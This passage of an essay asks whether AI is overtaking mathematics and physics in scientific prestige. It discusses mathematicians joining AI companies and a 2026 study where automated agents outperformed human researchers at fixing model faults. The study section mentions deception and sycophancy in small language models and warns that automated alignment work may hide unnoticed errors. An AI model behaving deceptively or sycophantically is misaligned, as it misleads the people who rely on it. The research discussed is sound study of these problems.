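AI companies also seem to want prestige from mathematics. According to Howlett, they believe that success in mathematics will persuade investors that superintelligence is near. Alper and colleagues complain that companies use mathematics to advertise their products. Solving a famous conjecture is good advertising only if people already admire those who can do it. That admiration may fade if machines regularly solve the most celebrated problems, because the public may stop thinking that mathematics takes special brilliance.

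The companies have gained power over mathematicians without necessarily gaining their respect. Alper and colleagues fear that mathematicians will start choosing problems because AI can handle them, rather than because experts think they matter. Bourdieu expected something like this when a field loses autonomy, because people who control its institutions can then exercise what looks like scientific authority, whatever specialists think of their science. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* reports that almost everyone at a mathematics conference in August 2026 hated the AI industry, but that all four colleagues at the author's lunch table paid for AI services and used them in their research.

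AI companies still need mathematicians' approval to some extent. In September 2026 Gowers and other leading mathematicians formed an independent group to advise them, and OpenAI has consulted it about how to release new results. The group's role is a little like that of the biologists who vouched for physicists, though its members may mainly be trying to limit the damage.

### Why do mathematicians join AI companies?

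On the day he received his Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI. The medal is the highest honour in mathematics, so he did not need the move for prestige. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place to work on it. A Harvard professor who works on safety at OpenAI said he was humbled to welcome him, so the medal evidently carried prestige among the company's staff.

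Tsimerman also lost some esteem by moving. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports harsh criticism of his decision. According to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026), he risked his career less than most people would, because he took leave from the University of Toronto rather than resigning. He therefore resembles the tenured star in Braun's model.

People from other disciplines have made similar moves. Several of Anthropic's founders were physicists, and the philosopher Amanda Askell works there on Claude's character. But these well-known examples don't show how common such moves are or whether prestige caused them. Alper and colleagues say that industry attracts mathematicians with lucrative jobs, other monetary rewards, computing resources and stimulating work. They add that universities are short of money and that academic jobs are insecure. They don't mention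 prestige, although people may be reluctant to cite it as a reason.

Mathematicians may also leave because they expect their own field to decline. At the press conference after he won his medal, Tsimerman said he didn't think the profession would survive in its present form. Braun's model shows why this matters. Suppose a mathematician gives reputation a weight of 0.7 and resources a weight of 0.3, and expects the following:

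| | Reputation | Resources | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in mathematics, before AI could prove major theorems | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Stay in mathematics, now | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Join an AI company | 50 | 90 | 62 |

She used to be better off staying, but now she is better off leaving if she loses little by moving. Yet the company offers her no more reputation than before, and still less than mathematics does. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that even a large migration into AI wouldn't prove that scientists go there for standing.

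### Could alignment researchers lose standing too?

AI may also reduce the value of expertise in AI itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model and comparing scores.

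For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Running them for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour for each agent and not counting the computers used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

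The contest favoured the agents in two ways. They could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck raised it more. Suppose all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 5 points. The best of 150 would then look about 13 points better than it was. The best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would look only about 5 points better.

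The scoring was also demanding. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 40%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests scores about 34% (the cube root of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2), but one that closes 90% on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who could have seen that failure and tried again might well have fixed it.

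In a second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. So when existing tests can measure a fault, an experienced researcher's suggestions may already be of little use to the agents.

Someone still has to decide what to measure and build the tests, and Chen and colleagues see this as a job for people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* gives a reason to expect such judgement to stay valuable. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and automated research on them could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. In the TASTE study, the best AI model seemed to judge safety proposals less reliably than people did.

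In both mathematics and alignment, then, AI has most devalued the skills whose results a computer can check. If this continues, mathematicians and AI researchers could both lose some prestige, rather than prestige passing from the first group to the second, and the companies that own the best models could gain power over both.

### What would show a reversal?

Better evidence would compare how people treat a record in AI with how they treat an equally good record in physics or mathematics.

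| Measure | What a reversal would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem | Physicists and mathematicians think more highly of success in AI than of equal success in their own field | Mostly public statements, many of them hostile to AI companies |
| Judgement of papers | Referees in physics or mathematics rate the same paper higher under a famous AI researcher's name | The experiment with Smith's name covered only finance |
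| Posts and prizes | Physics and mathematics departments appoint AI researchers for work done in AI | The 2024 Nobel Prizes, though physicists disagreed about one of them |
| Movement | Scientists join AI even when it offers no better pay, computers or job security | Individual cases in which several of these differed |
| Choice of problems | Specialists adopt AI researchers' view of which problems matter | Warnings from mathematicians, but no count of how many have changed topic |

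On these measures, AI has clearly risen in rank, but the evidence that it has overtaken physics or mathematics is weak. The best evidence that AI researchers have gained authority in an older science comes from chemistry, where they earned it by using AlphaFold to solve one of chemists' own problems. Mathematicians now follow AI much more closely, but they could be doing so out of fear of a rival as easily as out of respect.

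Governments could help researchers separate mathematicians' motives for moving to AI companies. Alper and colleagues want public funding for computers that university mathematicians can use. If some universities get these computers before others, researchers could compare how many mathematicians leave each group for AI companies. If departures fell clearly where the computers arrived, that would suggest people had been leaving for computing power. If departures continued at the same rate, pay, prestige and fear for the profession would remain as explanations. Universities could then help test the role of pay by matching the companies' offers.
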